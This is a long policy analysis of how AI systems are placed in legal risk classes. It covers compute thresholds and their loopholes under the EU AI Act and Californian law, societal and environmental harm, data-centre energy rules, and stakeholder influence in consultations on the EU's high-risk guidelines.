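In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluation organisation METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research, and concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version, because that evidence might help other developers speed up.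 METR had no power to change the classification.

Capability levels indicate danger more directly than compute does, since a test can measure whether a model helps someone make a weapon. But the company writes the threshold, usually runs the tests and can revise the policy. A test can also miss an ability that a more skilled user would draw out. California combines the two approaches. It uses compute and revenue to determine which developers must publish a safety framework, and it requires the framework to set out the developer's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

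### Does compute track danger?

The case for compute is that a developer knows it early and can calculate it in a standard way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* adds that outsiders may be able to verify it, because the companies that run data centres can see large training runs. A benchmark score is available only after training, and a developer can argue for weeks about whether the test was fair. Still, checking a declared figure is easier than finding a run that nobody declared, and the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* examines both problems. (The Centre is the European Commission's research service.)

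The link between compute and ability weakens as training methods improve. Suppose developers need a third as much compute each year as the year before to reach the same ability. A model that first required 10^25 FLOP would require about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later, far below a threshold that once covered models of that ability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules.

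Distillation can have a similar effect immediately. Suppose a developer trains a parent model with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer then uses it to generate 5 trillion tokens of private training data for a model with 20 billion parameters. Generating the data takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training the smaller model takes 6 × 10^23. The total of 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP is less than half the EU threshold, because the parent's training does not count. The smaller model might keep much of the parent's skill at a dangerous task.

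Training compute also excludes the compute used to run a model. If a model solves a hard problem in 2 percent of attempts, and a program can recognise a correct answer, then 100 attempts give an 87 percent chance of at least one solution (1 − 0.98^100). The user has made the model far more useful without changing its class. Fine-tuning also takes little compute, typically less than 1 percent of that used for the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The European Commission normally treats someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

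Regulators cannot solve these problems just by lowering the threshold. *Small models, big threats* (2026) estimated the compute needed for several campaigns of societal harm and compared it with ordinary workloads, such as transcribing calls, detecting spam and predicting protein structures. Several of the campaigns needed no more compute than existing access limits allow, but limits strict enough to block them would also disrupt many legitimate uses.

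The EU also has the opposite problem, because more and more models are entering a class meant for the most advanced ones. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) predicted in April that tens of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for the threshold to be updated. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page shows that lawmakers intended the figure as an initial one that would change with technology. Yet the consolidated text of 27 July on the Commission's *Article 51* page still has 10^25.

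Raising the threshold to 10^26 would match the American laws and spare providers whose models have fallen behind. It would also leave more distilled and efficient models below the threshold, so the Commission would need to be more willing to designate such models individually. But the Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the compute threshold and put off work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

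### Proposals for other measures

CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* reports that researchers at the Joint Research Centre suggest "reach", the number of people who use a model, as a key indicator of systemic risk. Reach matters when a small error affects millions of people. It is a poor measure of the danger from a model that helps one person make a weapon, and regulators learn a model's reach only after its release.

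CERRE (2025), a European think tank, objects to relying on any single number, since the Act is otherwise meant not to favour particular technologies. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a trade-off between compute, which is easy to measure but may be a poor proxy for risk, and statistics on use after release, which may track risk better but are harder to collect. It suggests exploring thresholds that combine compute with test results, and thresholds based on the organisation. It notes that experts still disagree about whether compute thresholds should exist.

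*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes, more modestly, that compute may work best as a cheap first filter for deciding which developers to examine more closely. This seems right. A developer could report its compute before training, and a regulator could then order tests on the finished model and base the developer's duties on the results. The filter would still miss small models with dangerous specialist skills, so regulators would also need a criterion based on the type of training data or output, as the argument over ESM3 illustrates.

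### One product, two classes

The class of a model and the class of its use are separate questions. Suppose the applicant-ranking tool runs on the model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Under EU law, the combinations look like this:

| Product | Class of the model | Class of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant-ranking tool on the large model | Presumed systemic risk | High-risk |
| Spelling checker on the same model | Presumed systemic risk | Not high-risk |
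| Applicant-ranking tool on a narrow model trained with 10^22 FLOP | Not general-purpose | High-risk |

For the first product, the model's developer must address systemic risks, and the software company must meet the requirements for high-risk recruitment systems. A company that made both the model and the recruitment software would have both sets of duties. Even a general chatbot can fall into two classes, because its provider's marketing can make it a high-risk system.

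Fine-tuning the model on the agency's hiring records would not normally make the software company the model's provider. With 50,000 past applications of 2,000 tokens each, the formula gives 6 × 10^19 FLOP, far below the Commission's threshold of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a third of the compute used to train the original model.

Neither class can replace the other. Tests for weapons or cyberattacks would probably not reveal that the tool ranks disabled applicants lowest, since that bias may come from the agency's records. The software company can test the rankings but needs the developer's help to understand the model. The Act normally requires the developer to supply documentation for this purpose, but it exempts free, open-source models that are not in the systemic-risk class. A company that builds its hiring tool on one of those models may therefore have to work out the model's limits itself.

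## Harm to society and the environment

Most legal risk classes depend on harm to identifiable people who could in principle complain, such as a disabled applicant whom the ranking tool puts last. The European Commission can add a use to Annex III only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* page. The Commission must consider how many people the system could harm and whether it would harm one group disproportionately. It must also weigh the benefits to "society at large", but the article has no matching criterion for harm to society.

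Exceptions include the EU's systemic-risk class for models, which covers harm to society, and US federal policy, which covers critical infrastructure and strategic assets. According to a Kennedy School paper quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *What does safe responsible AI really mean*, the general pattern arose because frameworks such as the AI Act borrow heavily from the rules for medical and behavioural research, whose main concern is the individual research subject.

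### Individual, collective and societal harm

In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and distinguishes three kinds by whose interest it is. If a biased face recognition system leads police to stop the wrong person, that person suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms to the members of a group, here the people of colour whom the system misidentifies. Societal harm affects an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, which everyone shares, including people whom the system never scans. Similarly, people who will never apply to the public agency still have an interest in a civil service that hires fairly.

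Smuha gives three reasons why lawsuits by individuals protect society's interests poorly. People may not know that an AI system harmed them. Their loss may be too small to justify the cost of a case. Or they may have consented, for example by giving an app their data in return for a free service, even though a political campaign then uses the data to manipulate other voters.

Societal harm also tends to build up slowly, through many uses by many organisations. One benefits office whose staff cannot explain their software's recommendations does limited damage to the rule of law. If hundreds of offices work this way, officials in general become less accountable for their decisions, but perhaps no single office feels responsible.

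Smuha criticised the 2021 proposal for the AI Act for assessing each system in isolation and ignoring societal interests in its test for adding new high-risk uses. She also criticised it for not listing emotion recognition as high-risk. Lawmakers later added emotion recognition to the list, but Article 7 still has no separate test for societal harm. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's trade board, Kommerskollegium, likewise argues that EU rules overlook the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems.

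Her remedies, drawn from environmental law, include published impact assessments that anyone can comment on, an agency that monitors AI's effects on society, and a right to challenge public decisions in court without proving personal harm. She accepts that damage to the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, but suggests breaking the rule of law down into concrete elements, as existing international indices do. Such an index could show that the rule of law is declining in a country, but it could hardly show which of a thousand AI systems contributed. It therefore seems better suited to monitoring than to classification.

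### Recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show each user. If it favours angry political posts, no single user loses much, but public debate may suffer. In 2023 the European Parliament tried to classify the recommender systems of social media platforms with over 45 million users as high-risk by adding them to Annex III, along with AI for influencing voters, according to EUbusiness. Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* connects the addition with the "very large online platforms" that the Commission designates under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services.

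The final Annex III includes AI for influencing elections but not recommender systems. The election entry usually doesn't cover recommenders, because it depends on a system's intended purpose. Recommenders are usually meant to hold people's attention, and any effect on an election is a side effect. Negotiators probably thought the Digital Services Act already dealt with recommenders.

That law requires very large platforms to assess their systemic risks at least once a year, including effects on elections, public debate, public health and children. The platforms must examine how their recommender systems contribute to these risks, take reasonable measures against them and pay for an independent audit.

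If a recommender discouraged one in a thousand of a platform's 45 million voting-age users from voting, the 45,000 lost votes could decide a close election. Hardly any of the affected users would notice, and none could show a court much harm. The Digital Services Act doesn't require anyone to identify them, because the platform must consider its effect on the election as a whole. The AI Act's high-risk duties would fit this case less well. Human oversight, for example, is more practical for a tool that ranks 5,000 applicants than for a recommender that makes billions of choices about which posts to show.

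But a threshold based on user numbers can miss the combined reach of smaller platforms. Five platforms with 10 million users each could run the same recommender and none would have these duties, although together they would reach more people than a platform just above the threshold.

### Where the AI Act mentions the environment

Parliament's 2023 position would also have counted significant harm to the environment when deciding whether a system was high-risk. When negotiators reached a deal that December, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* announcement still named environmental sustainability among the things to protect from "high risk AI". The final Act mentions the environment or energy in several places:

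| Provision | Content |
|---|---|
| Article 1 | Includes environmental protection in the Act's aims |
| Article 3 | Counts serious harm to the environment as a "serious incident" |
| Article 40 | Calls for standards to reduce high-risk systems' use of energy and other resources, and for energy-efficient development of general-purpose models |
| Article 95 | Encourages voluntary codes of conduct that cover environmental sustainability |
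| Annex XI | Requires providers of general-purpose models to document known or estimated energy consumption |

None of these provisions makes a system high-risk. The history of the text suggests that environmental harm does not count under Article 7, since Parliament named the environment separately from fundamental rights and the final test omits it. A lawyer could still argue that it counts, because Article 1 lists environmental protection among the fundamental rights that the Act protects. The definition of a safety component does not support this argument, as it covers dangers to people and property.

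The provision on serious incidents, which the European Commission (2025) interprets in draft guidance, has a similar limit. Only providers of systems already classified as high-risk and of models with systemic risk must report such incidents. If software advised farmers to use too much fertiliser and the runoff killed the fish in a river, the harm would fit the definition of a serious incident. But the provider would probably have no duty to report it, because Annex III does not list such software.

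Documenting energy use is a firmer duty, but its scope is unclear. *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026) criticises a loophole for the energy used to run a model after training, which is often a large share of the total. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) describes the duty as covering both training and operation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider that does not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used. *VERA* (2026), which presents a dashboard for checking language models against the Act, points out that deployers of a downloadable model may be unable to observe its energy use themselves.

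UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, gives the environment more weight. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) quotes its principle on climate change, which says that everyone involved in an AI system's life cycle should reduce the system's environmental impact and prevent unsustainable use of natural resources. UNESCO's ethical impact assessment, a questionnaire mainly for public bodies that buy AI, turns such principles into questions about a particular project. A public agency that used it would consider the ranking tool's environmental impact as well as its fairness. But the assessment does not assign a legal class, and governments do not have to use it. Canada's scored questionnaire goes further in one respect, because harm to an ecosystem can raise a system's impact level. The OECD's framework only records environmental quality in a single line.

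Binding rules are rare elsewhere too. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) counts 36 frameworks on AI's environmental impact, only six of which have legal force. A bill in Panama uses wording close to UNESCO's, but it would only require institutions that develop AI to "strive" to reduce their carbon footprint.

### Energy, water and emissions

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Google measured the resources that its Gemini assistant uses. The median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity (less than a television uses in nine seconds) and 0.26 millilitres of water (about five drops). Google had cut the energy per prompt 33-fold in a year.

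A provider with a billion such prompts a day would use:

0.24 Wh × 1,000,000,000 × 365 ≈ 88 GWh a year

It would also use about 95 million litres of water. The true totals would probably be higher, because a median doesn't reflect how much the most demanding prompts use. If one prompt in a hundred took 24 Wh, perhaps because it started a long research task, the total energy would roughly double while the median stayed the same.

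Training an AI model can take less energy than running it. A training run that reaches the EU's compute threshold in 29 days on 10,000 chips uses about 7 GWh if each chip draws one kilowatt, including cooling. Answering a billion prompts a day would use the same amount in 29 days. A rule that covered only training would therefore miss most of the energy a popular model uses over its lifetime.

The totals for data centres are much larger, but they include streaming, cloud storage and other services as well as AI:

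- **Electricity:** Data centres used 448 TWh in 2025, more than all but ten countries, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Energy, water use and pollution of AI and data centres* (2026). The European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) cites a projection of 945 TWh by 2030.
- **Emissions:** The 400 largest US data centres emitted more greenhouse gas in a year than Denmark, according to a Harvard study covered in The Energy Mix's *Study Estimates Magnitude of U.S. Data Centre Pollution* (2026). The data predate most of the AI boom.
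- **Water:** By 2030, AI's water use will match the needs of 1.3 billion people, according to a United Nations University report described in Water Online's *Rising Emissions, Depleting Water And Vanishing Land*.

The water projection is hard to reconcile with Google's five drops unless the two count different things. Google's figures imply about 1.1 litres per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, even 945 TWh would take only about two litres a day for each of 1.3 billion people, roughly what a person drinks. The United Nations University probably also counts the water used to generate the electricity. Anyone defining an environmental class would have to decide what to count before setting a cut-off.

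### Why a class for each system misses the total

If the ranking tool uses as much energy per application as a Gemini prompt, processing 5,000 applications a year takes 1.2 kilowatt-hours, about as much as a kettle uses in half an hour. That energy use would not justify classifying the tool as high-risk.

Suppose a regulator puts every system that uses more than 1 GWh a year in a stricter environmental class. A chatbot that handles a billion prompts a day is far above the cut-off. If the same prompts are split equally among a thousand smaller products, each uses about 88 MWh a year, less than a tenth of the cut-off, so none is in the class. Total electricity use and its effect on the climate are the same. Lowering the cut-off would bring in more products, but each would still account for a tiny part of the harm.

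### Ratings, thresholds and data-centre law

One alternative is to rate models by efficiency. The European Commission has consulted companies on how to measure energy use in training and operation, partly to help design a possible energy and emissions label, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) compares such information to a car's fuel consumption per 100 kilometres. It argues that companies should have to publish measures like the AI Energy Score, an efficiency rating created by the researcher Sasha Luccioni.

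A label would help an agency choose between two models that rank applicants equally well. It would not limit total consumption, because a 33-fold cut in energy per prompt saves no energy if people send 33 times as many prompts. *Expert Assessment* (2025) warns that companies may pursue "Green AI" initiatives more to cut costs than to protect the environment.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* would instead treat environmental damage as a systemic risk under the AI Act. It argues that climate change affects every member state and that the harm is self-reinforcing, since a hotter planet increases demand for cooling and therefore for energy. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already lists environmental consequences among the risks to consider. But the Act defines systemic risks as specific to the most advanced capabilities, and high electricity use is not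 specific to them, since a weak, inefficient model can use as much power as a strong, efficient one.

The argument for using energy law is that the problem is not specific to AI. Smuha argues that rules not limited to AI may sometimes work better for societal harm in general. A data centre's electricity meter records the total consumption whether the building runs one large chatbot or a thousand small tools, and nobody has to divide that total among systems. The strain on local water and power supplies also depends on where the data centre is, which a system's class does not reflect.

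The EU already requires data centres of at least 500 kilowatts to report their energy performance, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026). In September 2026, the Commission adopted a scheme that rates larger data centres from A to G on energy and water efficiency, CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers* reports. The scheme does not set a minimum standard, but Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* predicts that it will affect access to green finance. The Commission is consulting on minimum standards until 14 December and plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027.

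These ratings can also mislead. *The Fallacy of Sustainable Generative AI* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2026) examines "power usage effectiveness", which divides a data centre's total electricity use by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A lower ratio is better. Suppose a data centre uses 136 GWh, including 100 GWh for computing, so its ratio is 1.36. It then doubles the electricity it uses for computing to 200 GWh and installs better cooling, bringing the total to 242 GWh. The ratio improves to 1.21, but total consumption rises by 78 percent.

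More efficient chips can reduce a data centre's energy use but worsen its ratio of total energy to computing energy. If computing falls from 100 to 80 GWh and the other 36 GWh stays the same, the data centre saves 20 GWh, but its ratio rises from 1.36 to 1.45. Onitiu and colleagues want regulators to show the trade-offs behind each score, compare improvements with a baseline that includes local water stress, and monitor whether growing demand cancels the gains. Publishing total consumption next to the grade would be a simple start. This matters in the EU because data-centre capacity there may grow from 12 gigawatts in 2025 to 28 by 2030, according to The Irish Times' *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (2026).

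Energy law seems the better place to limit AI's energy use, but it doesn't address damage caused by a system's outputs. If software at a waterworks releases chlorine into a river, the harm comes from one identifiable system, and testing or human oversight could prevent it. Adding environmental harm to Article 7 would let the Commission list such uses even when they don't endanger people, but only within Annex III's eight areas, which probably don't cover the fertiliser software.

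EU data-centre law also does not rate data centres outside the EU, so if the agency's ranking tool runs in Virginia, its data centre will have no EU rating. A label on the model could still show the agency how much electricity a typical task uses.

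## Public consultation and stakeholder influence

In 2023, the European Parliament failed to make social media recommender systems high-risk or to have environmental harm count towards a system's risk class. People outside government have even less say over how the classes are defined. The most open way for them to influence the definitions is a public consultation, in which an official body publishes questions or a draft and invites comments. Judging whether the comments changed anything requires the text from before and after the consultation, and some evidence that the comments caused the differences.

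### How the OECD framework gained a fifth dimension

The OECD's framework for describing AI systems is the clearest case. More than sixty experts worked on the OECD's first draft between February 2020 and March 2021. The OECD then invited comments from 31 May to 30 June 2021. People could write comments, or spend 5 to 15 minutes applying the draft to a real AI system in an online survey. The OECD asked:

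- whether to separate core criteria from more technical ones;
- which criteria should be core and which optional;
- whether people could classify systems consistently and reliably with the core criteria;
- which criteria belonged in a more detailed, technical framework;
- whether particular industries or applications needed their own criteria.

The OECD thanked 22 respondents by name for their written comments. At least seven were companies or trade associations, including Intel, Lenovo and two insurance associations. Six were public bodies, such as the Government of Canada. Four were civil society groups, and three were research or standards organisations. One respondent, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had a link to the draft through its director of data science, who had co-chaired the expert group behind it.

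The draft had four dimensions: Context, Data and Input, AI Model, and Task and Output. The final version of February 2022 has five, because the OECD split Context in two.

| Criterion | Draft, May 2021 | Final framework, February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Users, affected people and their degree of choice | Context | People and Planet |
| Human rights | Context | People and Planet |
| Well-being | Context (optional) | People and Planet |
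| Potential to displace human work | Task and Output | People and Planet |
| Sector, business function, critical functions, breadth of deployment | Context | Economic Context |

In the OECD's *What do AI systems and cows have in common?*, Marko Grobelnik, another co-chair of the expert group, credits the consultation with putting People and Planet at the centre. Most contributors had suggested making it a more explicit focus. This is good evidence of influence because Grobelnik helped to write the framework, though a count of the contributors who made the suggestion would strengthen it.

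The change mainly made effects on people more prominent. The draft already covered human rights and whether people could opt out, but an official who completed only the core criteria could have left out well-being. The OECD could also make this concession easily, because a profile imposes no duties and companies therefore had little reason to resist a layout that put people first.

The other questions had less visible results. The OECD kept a single framework. It marked which criteria are hard to answer reliably, but this is only a mild version of the split between core and optional criteria. It did not write separate criteria for each industry.

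### The White Paper consultation of 2020

The European Commission's 2020 consultation on its White Paper had much higher stakes because the Commission was preparing a law. It received 1,215 contributions, according to the memorandum attached to the Commission's 2021 proposal. Citizens sent 406 of them, companies and business associations 352, civil society groups and trade unions 160, academic and research institutions 152, and public authorities 73. The other 72 came from respondents outside these groups.

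Respondents to the consultation disagreed about the White Paper's central idea that new compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk applications. According to the Commission's report, 42.5 percent agreed with it, 30.6 percent doubted it, and most of the rest had other opinions. Among businesses, 54.6 percent agreed.

The 2021 proposal reserved most duties for high-risk systems, as most of these businesses wanted. Their replies weren't the source of this limit, because the Commission had suggested it before anyone replied. The test for whether a system was high-risk changed more, as the proposal replaced the White Paper's two-part test of sector and use with lists of uses and products. Replies to the consultation may have contributed to that change, but the totals don't show which respondents' replies did.

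### From the 2025 questions to the 2026 draft

After the AI Act became law, the Commission consulted again, this time on how to interpret the high-risk class. The consultation was open from 6 June to 18 July 2025, in English only. It asked for practical examples of systems that were hard to classify, and for suggested changes to Annex III and the list of banned practices. Homo Digitalis' *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025) is the form completed by a Greek digital rights group with fewer than ten employees. The questionnaire runs to more than 80 pages, although respondents could skip the parts that did not concern them.

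The next stages were less public. *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), a response from BSA, a trade association for business software companies, includes the Commission's account of them. Member states gave their views through the AI Board, where their representatives meet. The AI Office held workshops in December 2025 and then circulated another questionnaire.

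The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, after various delays (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, 2026). The deadline for comments was first given as 23 June (William Fry, *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). By 18 June the deadline had moved to 23 July (Osborne Clarke, *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification*, 2026), so people had just over nine weeks to comment instead of five. The Commission also offered the draft in separate parts, so that someone interested only in education, for example, could skip the rest.

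In a submission, Liberties (2025), a civil liberties organisation based in Berlin, warned that the high-risk class might make banned practices look acceptable. It cited a Hungarian law that lets police identify protesters by their faces within moments. Hungary's government defends the system as only "near-instant", but Liberties argues that it amounts to live identification, which the Act mostly forbids.

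Liberties also wanted to add non-remote biometric identification to Annex III. Identification compares a person with many records in a database, whereas verification compares them with only one, as when a phone checks its owner's face. Homo Digitalis describes a Greek police device that could in theory let an officer photograph someone in the street without their consent and search police databases for a match. Liberties argues that such searches increase racial profiling.

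Homo Digitalis concentrated on migration. It described a Dutch system for scoring visa applicants, which it said consistently rated people from Morocco and Suriname as high-risk and sent them to an "intensive track" with long investigations. Annex III already lists software that assesses the risk posed by people who want to enter the EU. Homo Digitalis argued that the Dutch system was a form of banned social scoring, so the authorities would have to stop using it, not just add safeguards.

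The third submission came from the AI Accountability Lab, a research group. Del Pozzo Schneider and Pandit (2025), in *AIAL Feedback to European Commission's AI Act High-Risk Targeted Consultation*, looked for undefined terms and contradictions in the rules, mainly those on education. They also complained of an "extremely short character limit", which was 500 characters (about 80 words) in some boxes, and later published a longer version of their answers.

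Many of these requests could not have succeeded in the 2026 draft because the Commission limited it to the high-risk class. New bans and Annex III entries need separate legal acts. Liberties had also asked the Commission to count any change of the language model inside a high-risk system as a "substantial modification", which can require a new conformity assessment. The Commission left such questions to later guidelines. A request's absence from the draft is therefore weak evidence that the Commission rejected the argument for it.

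A change that follows a consultation is not always evidence that respondents influenced it. In 2025 the Commission asked which of eight kinds of component were safety components. One kind optimises a product's performance, and its failure would not directly endanger anyone. A year later, the Digital Omnibus excluded systems used solely for certain purposes, including performance optimisation. But the Commission had already drawn this distinction in its question, and Parliament and the Council negotiated the Omnibus in a separate process.

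It is also unclear whether Liberties influenced the consultation on the template for fundamental rights impact assessments. Liberties had urged the AI Office to consult civil society before completing the template, and the Commission later invited comments on a draft. This was roughly what Liberties had asked for, but the Commission consults on most of its guidance and might have done so anyway.

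### What businesses and actuaries wanted changed

Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, reported that business groups were warning as the consultation closed that the draft guidelines would put too many systems in the high-risk class. BSA and the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK), which represents German businesses of all sizes, both made this case in July 2026. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) gives the view of a profession that calculates insurance risks. The three organisations wanted somewhat different things from the guidelines.

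| Issue | BSA | DIHK | Actuarial Association of Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose systems | Contract terms that exclude high-risk uses should count, and a customer who ignores them should be responsible | Distinguish intended purpose from foreseeable misuse, with sample wording | Judge purpose by actual and reasonably foreseeable use |
| Human review | Outputs that need substantive human interpretation should not count as material influence | Tools under meaningful human oversight should generally not be high-risk | An actuary's approval should count as oversight under the filter |
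| Mistakes in using the filter | A transition period for mistakes made in good faith | Penalties only for deliberate misrepresentation | Guidance on how the profiling rule affects insurance pricing |
| Annex III | Read "recruitment" narrowly | Exempt some small companies | Add some automated insurance decisions |

All three would give human review more weight than the Commission does. Their requests have the same weakness as the formal human review in the applicant-ranking example. The actuaries have the best case, because EU insurance law already requires them to validate and challenge a model's outputs, and their professional rules also bind them. A recruiter may be free to override a score but usually has no duty to validate or challenge it.

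The actuaries' position on general-purpose systems conflicts with BSA's. Suppose a company sells a chatbot under a contract clause that forbids its use in hiring, but can see that many customers use it to compare applicants. Under BSA's approach, the clause would keep the chatbot out of the high-risk class. If purpose depends on actual and foreseeable use, the clause would probably not be enough. BSA replies that a provider may have little control over what its customers do, or may not even be able to see what they do.

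BSA also asked for an exemption for software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful", which the draft does not exempt. Its example was a system that decides whether an applicant has the experience required for a job, using criteria set by a recruiter and with a recruiter checking the result. BSA would call this a narrow procedural task. That is plausible if the criterion is five years with a driving licence, but much less so if the system has to decide whether running a student club counts as management experience. The request also conflicts with the profiling rule.

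DIHK's position on hiring is less clear. It accepts that CV screening and candidate ranking may warrant the high-risk class, but elsewhere in the same statement it wants the class to focus on "fully automated" employment decisions, with more proportionate rules for systems whose outputs a person reviews. The agency's tool ranks candidates and a person reviews the ranking, so DIHK's statement could be used to argue for or against classifying the tool as high-risk.

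For small companies, DIHK would consider both company size and the number of people affected. This would help a café that uses AI to rank six applicants for a summer job. The number of people affected seems a much better criterion than company size, because a software company with five employees could sell a ranking tool to a thousand employers.

The actuaries' most specific request was to exempt systems that rely solely on generalised linear models or generalised additive models, provided people supervise them. In a generalised linear model, each customer factor, such as age or smoking, has a fixed weight, and the price depends on the weighted total. Generalised additive models also let a factor's effect follow a curve. The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, had proposed the same exemption in April 2026.

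These models are easier to inspect than a neural network, which is a reason to regulate them more lightly. But the exemption depends on how easily experts can check a system rather than on how it affects people. If a life insurer charges a person with diabetes €600 a year instead of €300, the customer pays the same whether a linear model or a neural network produced the price, even though only the neural network would be high-risk.

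Some of the actuaries' suggestions could be seen as protecting their profession's traditional methods and the value of its approval, but others could cost insurers money. The Commission's draft covers software that sets the price of health insurance but not software that handles claims. The actuaries pointed out that refusing a claim can hurt a person as much as refusing to insure them. They suggested that the Commission consider adding automated claims decisions, fully automated decisions about whom to insure, and fraud systems that can put people on a shared industry database and so exclude them from cover.

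### Who takes part, and who gets their way

The most detailed figures on participation come from the Commission's earlier consultation on the definition of an AI system and the banned practices. The think tank CEPS (2025) analysed the answers to the consultation's 88 questions for the AI Office. It found that industry organisations, providers and deployers made up 47.2 percent of respondents and citizens 5.74 percent, and warned that the results might not fully represent the public's interests. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, puts the total at nearly 400 replies, which implies roughly 189 from industry and 23 from citizens.

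A third of the replies to the White Paper consultation had come from citizens. The two exercises are not directly comparable, but the drop is unsurprising. Anyone could have an opinion in 2020 on whether to regulate AI, but few people have a view on what "infers" means in Article 3, or the time to write one down, unless it is part of their job.

Unequal turnout can skew the result even if officials treat everyone equally. If each of the 400 respondents made one request and the Commission accepted one in ten from every group, industry would get about 19 changes and citizens would get two. Counting only accepted requests would make the Commission look biased towards industry, even though the imbalance came from who had replied. To test for bias fairly, researchers have to compare the share of each group's requests that officials accept.

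Political scientists have tried to do this for other kinds of regulation. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Yackee and Yackee examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 US federal rules from 1994 to 2001. They compared what commenters wanted with how the final rules differed from the drafts. Agencies appeared to change rules to suit business commenters but not other groups.

In *Lobbying in the European Union*, Klüver (2013) studied 2,696 interest groups and 56 policy issues. She used software to estimate each group's position from the wording of its submission, then checked whether policy had moved towards that position. Influence depended on how much information the whole coalition on one side of an issue supplied, how many citizens supported it and how much economic power it had.

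Neither study is about AI, and neither can easily rule out coincidence. An agency worried by a court case may soften a rule, and businesses that wanted a softer rule will then look influential. Klüver's finding is still useful for the high-risk guidelines. If the final version gives more weight to human review, crediting BSA or DIHK alone would make little sense, because both asked for it, as did the actuaries. Even the request about linear models is a poor test of the actuaries' influence, because EIOPA made it first.

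Another way to balance interests is to give stakeholders formal seats, as the AI Act does in its Advisory Forum. Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that in November the Forum elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and one to represent non-commercial views. The first works for a Portuguese AI analytics company. The second, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, is from the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, which had criticised the draft guidelines. This gives non-commercial groups a much larger share of representation than they usually have among consultation replies. But the Forum only advises, and its members still come from organisations.

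### How the public rates uses of AI

Surveys reach people who would never fill in an 80-page form. *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (Rainie, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 US adults, in which 28 percent supported using AI to review job applications and 41 percent opposed it. Seven percent supported letting AI make the final hiring decision, and 71 percent opposed it.

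Many people therefore care a great deal about who makes the final decision. Their view is closer to DIHK's position, or to the American "principal basis" test, than to the EU rule, under which human review does not change a system's class. This may not count against the EU rule, though, because someone who hears that AI will "review" applications may well assume that a person reads them too. People might have answered differently if the survey had explained that nobody would open the applications at the bottom of the list.

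The public and experts also judge AI differently. In *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate 71 scenarios involving AI, from healthcare to warfare. The experts saw less risk and more benefit. They also gave risk less weight in their overall judgment of a scenario, about a third of the weight they gave benefit, compared with about half for the public. If both groups rated a use 60 for benefit and 60 for risk, the public's overall score would be 60 − 30 = 30 and the experts' 60 − 20 = 40. The two groups would therefore have ranked the scenarios differently even if they had agreed on the risk and benefit of each one.

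In *Why (not) use AI?*, Mun and colleagues (2025) surveyed 197 people about ten possible uses of AI, including some that would replace workers, such as an AI lawyer, and others that would give personal health advice. Participants were less willing to accept the uses that replaced workers, and their answers varied with gender, employment, education and knowledge of AI. People who found a use unacceptable often argued from a rule instead of weighing risks against benefits. For example, someone might believe that a machine should never judge a person, however accurate it is.

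Such an objection cannot be rated by likelihood and severity. It fits better with a ban, and the EU's ban on social scoring partly reflects this kind of reasoning. Although the public dislikes AI that replaces workers, Annex III covers software that selects or manages workers but not software that takes over their jobs. That may be the right choice, because safeguards such as human oversight and documentation would not bring the jobs back, and employment policy is better suited to the problem.

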